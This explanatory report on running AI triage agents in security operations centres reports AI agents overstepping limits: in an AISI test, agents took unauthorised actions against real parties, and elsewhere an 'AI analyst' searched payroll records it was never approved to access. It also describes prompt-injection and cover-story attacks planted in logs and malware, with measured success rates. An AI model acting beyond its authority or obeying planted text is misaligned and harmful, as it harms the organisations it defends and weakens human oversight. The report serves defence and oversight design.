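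Changing the model can affect the results much more than repeating a run. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five freely downloadable models on the same 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks. Llama 3.1 8B caught 5 of the attacks. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but raised about 31 false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B had the same totals as GPT-4.1, though the two disagreed about two alerts. Qwen was smaller than all the models that did worse except Llama.

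A vendor that replaces the model inside its product could therefore change which threats the agent closes, even if the instructions stay the same. The team may not notice unless it keeps checking the closed threats.

### Actions outside the task

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win the maintainer's approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI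 has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were very different from those of a read-only triage agent. AISI gave its agents an attacker's task and open access to the internet, and switched off the filters that providers use to block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. A triage agent has a defender's task, and if it is truly read-only, it can search logs and write a verdict but can't change anything. The figure of 10 runs in 122 therefore doesn't estimate how often a triage agent would misbehave. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

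AISI's explanation is more general than its numbers. The agents kept looking for ways to finish a difficult task, and found some that AISI hadn't intended. A triage agent's task is to get through a queue. If it also had permission to edit detection rules, it could finish faster by switching off a noisy rule. None of the triage tests above gave an agent that permission, so they can't show whether one would use it.

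An agent with "read-only" access can still send information out of the organisation. Chen and colleagues note that verifying an indicator usually requires an outside database such as VirusTotal, which checks files and addresses. Each lookup sends information to that database, so an agent that chooses its own lookups decides what leaves the organisation. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but its security team did not notice them until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI had not set up monitoring of the agents themselves as they worked.

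## Letting an agent read what attackers have written

An agent that triages threat intelligence spends much of its time reading text that attackers wrote, including phishing emails, malware, and some of the forum posts and web pages that intelligence teams watch. A security vendor's report is safer, but it may quote an attacker's email or code. The agents in ALERT-BENCH missed attacks even when nobody was trying to fool them, and an attacker who expects an agent to read a text can write it to fool the agent.

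Attackers also write part of an organisation's own logs. When someone requests a web page, the server usually records the address they asked for and the name their browser gave, and the visitor can put any text in either. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that this requires nothing extra from the attacker, because the request that carries the attack also carries the text to the defender's model.

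### Instructions and evidence in one stream

A language model receives its instructions and the material it should examine as one stream of text. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains how this works in a scanner for malicious code. The scanner's software instructs the model, on the operator's behalf, to act as a malware analyst and judge whether a file is dangerous, then pastes the file in straight after those instructions. The model predicts what text should come next from everything it has received. The software can put labels around the file, but those labels are more text, and nothing forces the model to respect them. In what is called prompt injection, a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction can therefore affect the model as an instruction would.

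In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds each query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can change the command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text as a command.

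David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is only text and a prediction of what follows. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. These methods make an attack less likely to work, but they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that doesn't exist inside the model. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

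Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. They can usually repair such a program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", which they can't repair in the same way. A team should reduce the chance of an attack succeeding and limit the damage if it does, and the people who are responsible for the risk should know that no product will remove it. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

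Attackers could mislead a triage agent with false evidence even if it separated instructions from data perfectly. A database can store a visitor's text without being influenced by it, but a triage agent has to let the text influence its verdict, since its job is to judge the text. For example, an attacker can add a comment to a program claiming that the company's IT department approved it. If the agent believes the comment, it reaches the wrong verdict even though it correctly treated the comment as information about the program. Strictly speaking, this is deception rather than prompt injection, and it can work on people too. Most tests count deception and prompt injection together.

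### What the attacker can gain

Attackers benefit most directly when text they wrote leads the agent to dismiss a threat. For example, they might add text to a phishing email that the employee who receives it can't see, claiming that the security team sent the email as a training exercise. If the agent accepts this claim and closes the employee's report, the phishing website stays open to everyone else who received the email.

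An attacker can also plant false intelligence to make an agent recommend blocking a legitimate service. Suppose someone publishes a convincing analysis of a ransomware campaign and includes, among real indicators, the domain of the company that delivers a hospital's laboratory results. If the hospital blocks that domain on the agent's recommendation, the attacker has interrupted delivery of the results without breaking into anything. The attack works without a hidden instruction if the agent accepts the false claim. Checking whether other sources list the domain helps only if they didn't copy it from the same analysis.

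A third danger is that the agent leaks confidential data through one of its tools. Suppose an agent can search the hospital's logs and open web pages. Text in a malicious document could lead it to open a web address that contains the names of computers it found in the logs. The attacker, who runs that website, can then read the names in the site's visitor log. David C advises teams to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

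Finally, an ordinary lookup can alert the attacker to the investigation, even if nothing has manipulated the agent. A phishing email may contain a link that is different for each recipient, so if the agent opens it, the attacker learns that someone has taken an interest in that email. Uploading a suspicious file to a public scanning service can have a similar effect, because the file's author may be watching for it to appear there. Searching for the file's hash reveals less. An attacker who notices the investigation may move to new domains or act sooner. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but an agent set up to open links would make it on every email.

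### Attacks on AI analysis tools

Malware authors have been writing text for AI tools since at least January 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from the threat research group Cisco Talos, traces the practice through 84 samples from four malware families. The earliest was a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment, addressed to AI tools, that falsely describes the script as doing only harmless arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors.

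Early attempts were crude. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a half-finished program containing text that told any AI model to abandon its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and carried on with the analysis.

A year later, a much more elaborate attempt appeared in malware for Apple computers. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. It can steal browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords. It also carries 38 fake system messages that imitate the format a triage tool uses to pass data to its model. The messages report expired credentials, a full disk, a lack of memory and repeated failures. SentinelLABS concludes that they are meant to make an agent treat its session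 as failing and abandon or shorten the analysis.

Other attackers try to make the model refuse to continue. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) covers a script that the security company ESET traced to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group attacking targets in Ukraine. The group added a comment on a forbidden weapons topic, apparently hoping that the model's safety training would stop it from reading further. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware with similar text at the start of the file, where a scanner is likely to begin. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026) reported a different method, in which a software package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times so that a model would reach its input limit before it got to the malicious code.

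In these cases the attacker doesn't need a favourable verdict from the model if the software around it treats a missing verdict as a sign that there is no threat. ITmedia reports ESET's advice to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks. A team can test how its own system responds by giving it a file that the model will refuse to analyse.

None of these accounts describes an attack that fooled a working SOC. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fooled SOC would have closed the item and might never have discovered the mistake.

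### How often such text works

Fetterman reports that the most effective techniques in the Talos samples steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Real attackers used the text in these samples, but they probably couldn't tailor it to the tool that would read it.

Pandey and Bhujang measured how much the result depends on the kind of text and the task. They generated artificial logs of common attacks and added one of four kinds of text to a field an attacker could control. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify or summarise each log. The table gives the share of 120 malicious logs for which the text worked. In the defended version, the software labelled each field as untrusted and limited the model to a fixed set of answers.

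| Text added to the log | Classification, no defence | Classification, defended | Summary, no defence | Summary, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to ignore instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Command disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct commands never changed a classification, but false claims of authority often did. When the model was classifying, labelling the fields without restricting the answers worked better against those claims, reducing their success rate to 15%. Across all the tasks and kinds of text, including a third task in which the model recommended a response, the defended version cut the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average overstates the protection, because it includes commands that hardly ever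 worked, and an attacker can choose the kind of text that works best.

When the added text imitated the log's structure and there was no defence, 96% of the model's summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing. Pandey and Bhujang found that none of those summaries explicitly labelled the log benign, so a monitor that checked only for wrong labels would have missed them all. Analysts who rely on an agent's summary to close a case, as Elastic's now often do, could be misled by summaries like these.

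The best evidence on a current model comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulated the network of a large technology company. Ordinary software combined weak warning signs into alerts. The model then received each alert with some background and up to 25 of the events behind it, and was told to treat every field as untrusted data. It could close an alert by calling it benign with at least 70% confidence.

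Canale first added fixed commands to fields that attackers could write. Gemini 4, a recent Google model, closed no attacks because of them, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed one. Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for the same kinds of field, such as a program's file path or the reason given for a request, and tried again if the triage model didn't close the attack. The counts below that involve added text are calculated from Canale's percentages.

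| | Gemini 4 | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with text the attacker could write | 28 | 46 |
| Closed before the attacker added anything | 4 | 19 |
| Closed after the first attempt, out of the rest | 4 of 24 (17%) | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| Closed after all attempts, out of the rest | 4 of 24 (17%), within four | 15 of 27 (56%), within eight |

The text that worked was a cover story rather than an instruction. One such story falsely described the attacker's program as a debugging tool that an internal team had approved for urgent repairs. Canale points out that telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't help when the false story is itself data. A vendor's demonstration that its agent ignores direct commands is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. A better test would use an attacker who can revise the text after seeing the agent's verdict.

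The 17% for Gemini 4 is imprecise, since 4 successes in 24 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 37%. Canale also ran the model at a low reasoning setting, in a simulated network. The attacker in the test could see whether the SOC had closed an alert, which real attackers rarely can. But real attackers may be able to buy the same product and rehearse on it. If they practise on the live agent instead, they may leave a trail of failed attempts, which is one reason David C recommends logging what the model reads and does.

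Gemini 4 closed as many attacks before the attacker added any text as it did because of the text, so removing prompt injection would have prevented only half of those closures. But while an attacker benefits from an ordinary mistake only by luck, one who has a cover story that works can use it for the attack that matters most. A miss rate measured on an ordinary queue therefore doesn't show how well the agent would resist an attacker who has prepared for it.

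### Whether better design is the answer

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect text meant for a model to act on, because the model has to be able to read it, and that they should treat such text as evidence against the file. David C is less optimistic and warns against relying on filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

Fetterman is right that a program containing a message to an AI tool is suspicious. But Talos looks for malware that contains such messages, so its samples can't show how often attackers use text that looks ordinary. A note about approved maintenance could appear in a genuine administrator's script, so a filter that flagged every such note would raise many false alarms. A filter that ignored these notes would miss the cover stories in Canale's test.

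The strongest reply to David C's pessimism comes from researchers who assume the model will sometimes be fooled and design the rest of the system accordingly. David C points to early work of this kind by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and recommends the general approach of using ordinary code to restrict what the model can do. David C also passes on a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't search confidential logs, so the email couldn't make it leak them.

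Applied strictly, the same rule would prevent the agent from closing anything. A stranger has no authority to dismiss a report about their own email, so an agent that has just read the email shouldn't have that authority either. The agent could still escalate items or rank them by urgency. But most of the gain in Bono's trial depended on not reviewing the items the agent closed, and a team that followed the rule would have to review them all.

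Canale tested a compromise in which fixed rules send the riskiest alerts to analysts whatever the model concludes, and the model can close the others only when it reports high confidence. An adaptive attacker targeted seven attacks whose handling depended on the model. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but all seven attacks still reached analysts because each had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't affect. Seven attacks are too few to establish a rate. The protection also depends on an attack leaving several traces, but a reported email or a vendor's report may be the only trace a SOC receives.

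## Deciding how far to manage the agent as a person

SOC managers already supervise people who make mistakes and whom attackers try to deceive, and much of the advice on running agents draws on that experience. The advisers disagree about whether an agent resembles a person and, if so, what kind.

### A junior analyst, an insider or untrusted software

Pathak, a director of cyber security in critical national infrastructure, gives agents job descriptions and onboards them like new hires. Analysts took each agent through real cases with the sensitive details removed, corrected its reasoning and tightened its instructions. The agents produced useful output within a few weeks, but the team ran them alongside people for a couple of months before trusting them. The best reason for this approach is that an agent, like a new analyst, starts with no background on the organisation. Help Net Security's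 *Coaching AI agents* gives examples of the background it needs, such as which VPNs the company allows and who has permission to test its security. Elastic's agents seem to have improved largely because they received this kind of information.

Other advisers compare the agent to a possible insider threat, someone who could do harm with legitimate access. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends treating agents as potentially rogue employees or contractors. The best reason to do so is that an agent can misuse its access without any bad intent. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes an "AI analyst" at a large financial firm that searched personnel and payroll records during a phishing investigation. Nobody had approved the search, but the agent had a vague instruction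 and an account with access to the records. Patel doesn't name the firm, so the story is hard to check.

In the TechNadu interview *The Risks of AI Agents as High-Privilege Users That Never Pause*, Vincent Danen of the software company Red Hat advises engineers to treat agents as untrusted third-party software. Engineers already know how to run a program they don't trust, for example by giving it read-only files and access that soon expires. Those limits hold however the model behaves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, also treats AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, and warns that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. But it also warns that an attacker could use a compromised agent as an insider threat, so treating agents as software doesn't rule out comparing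 them to people.

In practice, all of these advisers want narrow permissions and close monitoring. They differ more over whether an agent with a good record should get more freedom. A junior analyst who does well for three months may start closing cases unsupervised, but untrusted software gets only the access its task requires, however long it has run without trouble.

The insider and software comparisons are also mostly about what an agent can reach or change. Controls based on them could have prevented the payroll search, but they wouldn't stop an agent from wrongly closing the freight report, because closing reports is its normal work. Only the junior analyst comparison offers a reason to trust the agent's closures, so a team needs to know where that comparison fails.

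### Habits that carry over

An agent should have its own account and a named person responsible for it, as Patel recommends. Huntress, another security company, points out in *AI Agent Security Risks* that one computer can run several agents, and without separate identities investigators can't tell which of them did what. Patel also recommends logging whether the agent acted automatically or a person approved its suggestion. With these records, a SOC that discovers an agent misunderstood one kind of alert can find and reopen other alerts the agent may have closed by the same mistake.

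Cisco Talos suggests giving an agent the access of an existing role, so that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised employee would. This is a sensible upper limit, but an agent should start with less. People often have more access than they use, and their employers rely on them to know when using it would be inappropriate. An analyst who could open payroll records during a phishing investigation would usually realise that they shouldn't. Giving an agent a job description doesn't supply that judgement, because the description is only more text in the prompt. Unit 42 warns against relying on such instructions for security, since models don't always follow them.

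A manager can also put an agent on probation, but the trial may show less than it seems to. Suppose an agent and a team of analysts triage the same queue for two months, and the agent catches all thirty real threats that arrive. Its true miss rate could still be around 10%. With so little evidence about a new analyst, a manager would also consider whether the analyst was careful, explained decisions well and asked for help when they needed it, but those impressions are less reliable for an agent.

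Managers also expect that even good employees will sometimes make a surprising mistake or fall for a trick. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the company's software limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI recommends putting the same controls on an agent that a company would put on a person in a similar situation.

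The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison between prompt injection and social engineering misleading. People can usually tell a customer's email from an employer's instruction more reliably than a language model can, but a limit on refunds works for both. The controls on a person in the same job are therefore a good minimum for an agent, though it may need more.

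### Why success on hard cases says little about easy ones

A manager who sees a junior analyst correctly analyze a difficult intrusion will reasonably trust that analyst with routine phishing reports. Schneier and Sanders (2025) explain why this usually works for people in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of what someone knows, become more common with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. They argue that language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across topics and are stated as confidently as correct answers.

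The claim that errors are spread evenly is probably too strong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions people find easy are also easier for models. But larger models trained to follow instructions still had no range of easy questions on which they made no mistakes.

Some newer models do better on hard questions than on easier ones. *PhysElite* (2026) tested models on physics problems at three levels of difficulty. Human contestants did steadily worse as the problems got harder, but most models did worst on the medium level. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored over 10 percentage points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones. The paper suggests this is because developers had trained the models on competition problems, which resemble the hard ones.

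The contrast is larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks included counting tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5%.

These tests show that a model can fail at something people find simple while succeeding at something they find hard. The tests are very different from triage, and they don't measure how often an agent would fail on easy alerts. Still, a cautious team will probably let its agent close the easiest items first, and a vendor's demonstration of a complex investigation is poor evidence that this is safe. The team should test the agent on each kind of item it will be allowed to close.

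If a team tells an agent to escalate anything it finds difficult, as it would tell a junior analyst, the agent may still not escalate the alerts it gets wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on questions from a graduate economics exam, some of which contained irrelevant information meant to mislead them. The models could identify the very hardest questions, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they were right. The misleading information did the most damage on questions they had rated as easy. Alerts often contain irrelevant details too, and an attacker can add more.

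### Updates and explanations

Pathak's team treats a model upgrade as a promotion and reviews the agent's permissions and role. The review is a good habit, but an upgrade is more like a new employee taking over someone else's account overnight. Unlike a promoted employee, an agent with a new model may lose old skills, as Tsegai and colleagues found when they swapped models.

When the agent's model is replaced, the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one, and probation should start again. It can be much shorter the second time, because the team can replay its saved cases in an afternoon. The new model will have no memory of those cases unless the software has kept notes or they were in its training data.

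Managers also learn whether to trust junior analysts by asking them to explain their decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how it reached its answer. Researchers have tested this by giving models a hint and checking whether their written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on it. Models without that training mentioned such influences even less often. People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, so agents differ from human analysts partly in degree.

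With an agent, though, a team can test the stated reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* proposes that a claim in the reasoning was irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. A SOC can run a similar test on the evidence. The hospital's agent closed the freight report, and one stated reason was that the campaign targeted freight companies. The hospital could edit a copy of the report to say that the campaign targets hospitals, then run the agent on it several times, since the verdict may vary between runs. If the agent closes the edited report every time, the campaign's target probably didn't decide the original verdict.

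### When one attack triggers five alerts

Suppose an attack triggers five alerts, and each reviewer misses 20% of alerts that come from attacks. If five reviewers each take one alert and their errors are independent, they will miss all five in about 0.03% of attacks (0.2⁵), or one in 3,125. But if one agent reviews all five and repeats the same error each time, it could miss all five in as many as 20% of attacks, or one in five.

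Real agents fall between these bounds. The alerts contain different evidence, and an agent's verdicts vary somewhat from run to run, so it may close one alert and escalate the next. But alerts from the same attack may involve the same computer, program and cover story.

The table shows how much these shared errors matter, assuming that the agent misreads every alert in some attacks and makes independent errors in the rest. The overall miss rate is 20% in every row.

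| Attacks the agent always misreads | Miss rate per alert | Attacks in which it misses all five alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 20% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.00% |
| 20% | 20% | 20.00% |

Almost all the attacks that get through are ones the agent always misreads. Independent errors rarely let an attack through, because the agent has five chances to notice it. A team that knows only the miss rate per alert can't tell which row describes its agent. It can find out by grouping its test alerts by attack and counting the attacks in which the agent closed every alert.

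Better models may not fix this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that as models get larger, their errors become less random on easy tasks but not on hard ones. A larger model may therefore make fewer mistakes on easy alerts but repeat the ones it does make.

Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, because they share training and procedures. But their errors may be much less alike than those of different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

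Suppose missed alerts were as correlated as forecasting errors, and each reviewer missed 20% of alerts. Two people would both miss an alert about 6% to 9% of the time and two models about 16%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Forecasting is a different task, so these figures only illustrate the risk, but a second model may add much less protection than a second person.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while chance would produce 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on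 rough numerical estimates. At the correlation it measured between models, 30 estimates would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Adding more models and taking a vote can lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. A SOC could instead escalate an item whenever any model flags it. This would catch some threats that a vote would dismiss, but each extra model would add false alarms.

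### Giving the agent a name and a job title

Analysts who know a manager may question their closures have a reason to check them carefully, but an agent has no job or reputation to lose. One manager interviewed for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) said that nobody would give an AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus. If people start to feel the agent is responsible for its mistakes, they may check its work less, even though only a person can answer for the result.

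Wiles and colleagues tested this with 813 managers in human resources and finance. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in each case.

The label made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes across all the managers. In an initial survey, however, 23% of managers worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. Among managers in such organisations, those who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts scored about 0.37 out of 1 for accuracy in finding errors, compared with 0.44 for those who thought a tool had. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points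 more to the AI. Labelling the drafts as a person's work produced no comparable fall in accuracy.

In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain the possible effect. People who find an error in a spreadsheet usually think they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve made it.

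The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The working paper is preliminary, and if the 23% share held in the experiment, the group that showed an effect had fewer than 200 people across all three labels. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had produced the drafts with it themselves, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had been on the team for six months and had done the work for them. Some managers may have relaxed because ALEX-3 seemed more established. This can't be the whole explanation, since Alex had also been on the team for six months.

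Managers in this group also asked for another review more often when they thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts (about 72% compared with 50%). Wiles and colleagues treat this as a sign of weaker personal oversight, but asking wasn't always a mistake, because the experiment rewarded managers for it when they had found fewer than half of the errors.

*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article written partly by the researchers behind Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), makes that study's result sound more general than it is. It reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect appeared in only one group.

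Calling the agent a tool doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts averaged only 0.48 out of 1. Designers and developers interviewed in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) associated the word "tool" with human review, limited tasks and clear ownership of decisions. But people may call a system a tool because they have already limited what it does. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) rejects both labels because "tool" suggests that the organisation doesn't need to change how it works, while "teammate" makes it less clear who is accountable.

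A SOC has little reason to give its agent a human name or a place on the organisational chart. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that calling AI an employee made managers keener to adopt it, so even a small risk that analysts will check the agent's work less carefully doesn't seem worth taking.

### What to borrow and what to drop

The hospital could keep most of Pathak's onboarding without treating the agent as a colleague. It could write down the agent's task, give the agent background about the hospital, run it alongside analysts and name the person responsible for it. The hospital would do better to treat the agent as untrusted software when deciding what it can access, because a good triage record is no reason to give it access to anything its task doesn't require.

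The hospital should stop assuming that trust in an agent builds up as it does with a person. After a good year, an analyst may reasonably take on new kinds of work with less supervision. A good year from an agent is evidence about one model with one set of instructions, on the kinds of item it handled. If the hospital changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of item, it needs new evidence before letting the agent close anything an analyst hasn't read.

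## Setting what the agent may do alone

A team that has evidence about one kind of decision can let the agent make only that kind. e2e-assure, which monitors customers' systems for attacks, sets autonomy separately for each class of action, even when one agent performs them all. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, told IT-Online that the level of automation should depend on an action's consequences. Under this principle, an agent can gather evidence or isolate one machine with little or no approval. It should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or affect more systems, and some actions should be off-limits.

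### Four questions about each action

Before letting the agent take an action alone, the team should ask how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, how soon someone would notice it, and what the team would lose by waiting for a person.

Most published advice covers only some of the factors that matter in deciding what an agent may do alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. e2e-assure uses reversibility, how far the damage could spread, and how easily someone can verify the evidence. Neither list includes how soon someone would notice a mistake, which matters because people can only reverse mistakes they know about.

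A rough calculation shows how the answers fit together. Suppose the agent's proposed action is wrong with probability p, and each mistake costs H. An approver catches a share q of the mistakes, spends time worth c on each proposal, and delays each correct action at a cost of D. Asking for approval is worthwhile when:

q × p × H > c + (1 − p) × D

If a mistake keeps doing damage until someone finds it, H grows with the time that takes.

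Suppose the agent cuts laptops off from the network when they look infected. If 2% of these isolations are mistakes and an employee loses four hours of work to each one, a person who reviewed every isolation first and caught every mistake would save an average of only about five minutes of work per isolation. The reviewer would probably need that long to read the case, and an intruder could be moving to other machines in the meantime. The agent should therefore isolate the laptop first and tell someone afterward.

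### An authority table for a hospital

The table applies the four questions to six actions. The entries are a starting point for an organisation like the hospital, and the risk owner should approve the final version.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Cost of waiting | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add context to an item | May mislead an analyst | Yes | When an analyst checks the sources | Analysts' time | Agent alone |
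| Lower an item's priority | A real threat waits longer | Yes | When an analyst reaches the item, if ever | Small | Agent alone if analysts read every item by a deadline; otherwise the same as closing |
| Close an item | A real threat goes unexamined | Yes, but the attacker may have acted by then | Often never | Analysts' time | Agent alone only for kinds of item the team has tested and keeps checking |
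| Block a domain | Staff lose a legitimate service | Yes, in minutes | Usually when staff complain | More people may visit a malicious site | Agent alone for a limited time, except for protected domains |
| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work normally | Yes, in minutes | Almost at once | An intruder may spread | Agent alone, with immediate notice, except for protected machines |
| Disable an administrator's account | Staff may be unable to run or repair essential systems | Yes, if another administrator is available | Usually within hours | An intruder may control many systems | Person on call approves |

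Adding context here means searching the hospital's own records. Opening a link or uploading a file to an outside service can warn an attacker, so those actions need their own rows.

Many SOCs never reach the bottom of their queue, so an agent that can move an item there by lowering its priority can effectively close it.

People outside the SOC have to decide what goes on the protected lists. Slankamenac wants leadership to decide which of the organisation's processes must keep running, and security staff to turn those decisions into controls. The hospital's lists would include the domain that delivers laboratory results and the computers that run clinical equipment.

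Disabling an administrator's account is the hardest case, because both a mistake and a delay could have severe consequences. Slankamenac and e2e-assure both favour human approval. While waiting for approval, the agent could take a smaller step alone, such as ending the account's open sessions. This would force an intruder to log in again without locking out the real administrator.

The agent shouldn't decide which row applies. If it can close "routine" reports and also judges which reports are routine, it sets its own limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, which they can do by setting conditions that ordinary code can check. For example, the hospital could stop the agent from closing any report with an indicator that matches the hospital's logs. The freight report would then have gone to an analyst,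 because one internet address matched. The rule would also send analysts some meaningless matches, and it would miss criminals who had moved to new addresses.

Software also has to enforce the table, since an agent may not always follow its instructions. Slankamenac argues that if a limit really matters, the agent shouldn't have the permission unless the workflow includes an approval step.

A permission can also give an agent more authority than it seems to. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* describes a flaw in a security product, published in August 2026. The flaw let people who could write and test detection rules trigger responses on other machines without the usual permission. The product's vendor has fixed it, and there is no record of anyone exploiting it. But an agent permitted only to write rules could have used it to take actions that its authority table reserved for people.

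### Why closing is a consequential action

In May 2026 guidance for defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change a system's state, and would limit autonomous actions to ones that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. This arguably means a human should approve closing an item, because dismissing a real attack can have a high impact. But closing an item changes its status and no computer or account, and an analyst can reopen it in seconds. A team that considers only what each action changes could easily treat closing an item like adding a note to it.

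The guidance also describes a SOC that gradually becomes more confident in its AI platform's ability to suppress false alarms. The example doesn't include anyone checking the suppressed alerts, so the team's confidence could grow even if some of them were real attacks.

When the hospital blocks a legitimate domain, someone complains and the team learns of the mistake. If the agent closes an item about a real threat, the team sees nothing at first, just as it would after a correct closure. After a year, a team will therefore know roughly how often its agent blocks the wrong domain, but very little about how often it closes the wrong item unless someone rereads the closed items.

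This also affects how many errors a team should tolerate. Slankamenac suggests that for some processes, leaders might accept that 1 or 2% of the agent's immediate actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. The figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. That tolerance is reasonable for isolating laptops, since the people affected will report most mistakes.

The same percentage would be a poor target for closures. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, 120 were malicious and the agent closed 880. If 2% of those closures were wrong, the agent would miss about 18 of the 120 threats, or 15%. When threats are rarer, the agent can miss a larger share of them at the same error rate. A team should therefore limit the share of real threats that the agent closes, rather than the share of closures that are wrong.

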